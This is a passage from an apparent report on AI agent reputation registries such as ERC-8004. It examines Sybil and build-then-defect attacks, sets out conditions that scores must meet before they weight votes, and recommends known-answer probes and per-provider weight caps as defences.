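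Verifying providers deals with both attacks more directly, since a provider can create any number of agents but can't easily become a different company. Unlike MiniRep's cap on clone groups, this also works when a provider uses several models. But it requires a central authority, which may make mistakes, be attacked or reject a legitimate newcomer that lacks the right documents. Friedman and Resnick describe a more private version, where an authority uses encryption to give each person exactly one pseudonym per community without revealing who holds it. Newcomers could then be trusted from the start, but an honest one that made a serious early mistake could never start again.

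Where no such authority exists, Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the combined influence of reviewers that share a source of funds. This limit has little effect on newcomers unless they share a funding source with many others, but an attacker that knows the rule can avoid it by funding its addresses from separate sources.

### Before a registry's scores could weight votes

At least five conditions would have to hold:

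- One controller's total influence has a limit, however many agents and reviewers it creates.
- Each piece of feedback comes from a real task, and someone independent has checked the result. Proof of payment isn't enough, because an attacker can hire its own agent through a second account and get most of the money back.
- The score estimates how often the agent is right on the kind of question being voted on. ERC-8004 feedback mixes ratings, response times and revenue, and even the tag "review" covers scores out of 5 and out of 100. Among 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the two average scores were essentially uncorrelated.
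- The record belongs to the agent that will vote. At present, a buyer can acquire an agent along with its good record, which spares a build-then-defect attacker the work of building one. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed extension, would make identities non-transferable, but an owner could still replace the model behind the name.
- Acquiring enough weight to change a decision costs more than changing it is worth. A registry that is safe for choosing a cheap service may be unsafe for approving a large payment.

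The first condition also affects how to compute the score. Hoffman and colleagues report a proof that a reputation score that is the same for every user cannot be both useful and resistant to Sybil attacks. A resistant score has to start from participants the user already trusts, much as EigenTrust starts from its pre-trusted computers. ERC-8004 partly supports this by letting users choose whose feedback to count, but most agents have no feedback from anyone.

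A designer using agents from such a registry today would do better to treat it as a directory for finding them. The designer can give new agents questions with known answers, keep their weight at zero until they have answered enough of them, and cap the combined weight of each verified provider's agents. This takes more work than reading a public score, but an attacker can't get past these checks by buying reviews.
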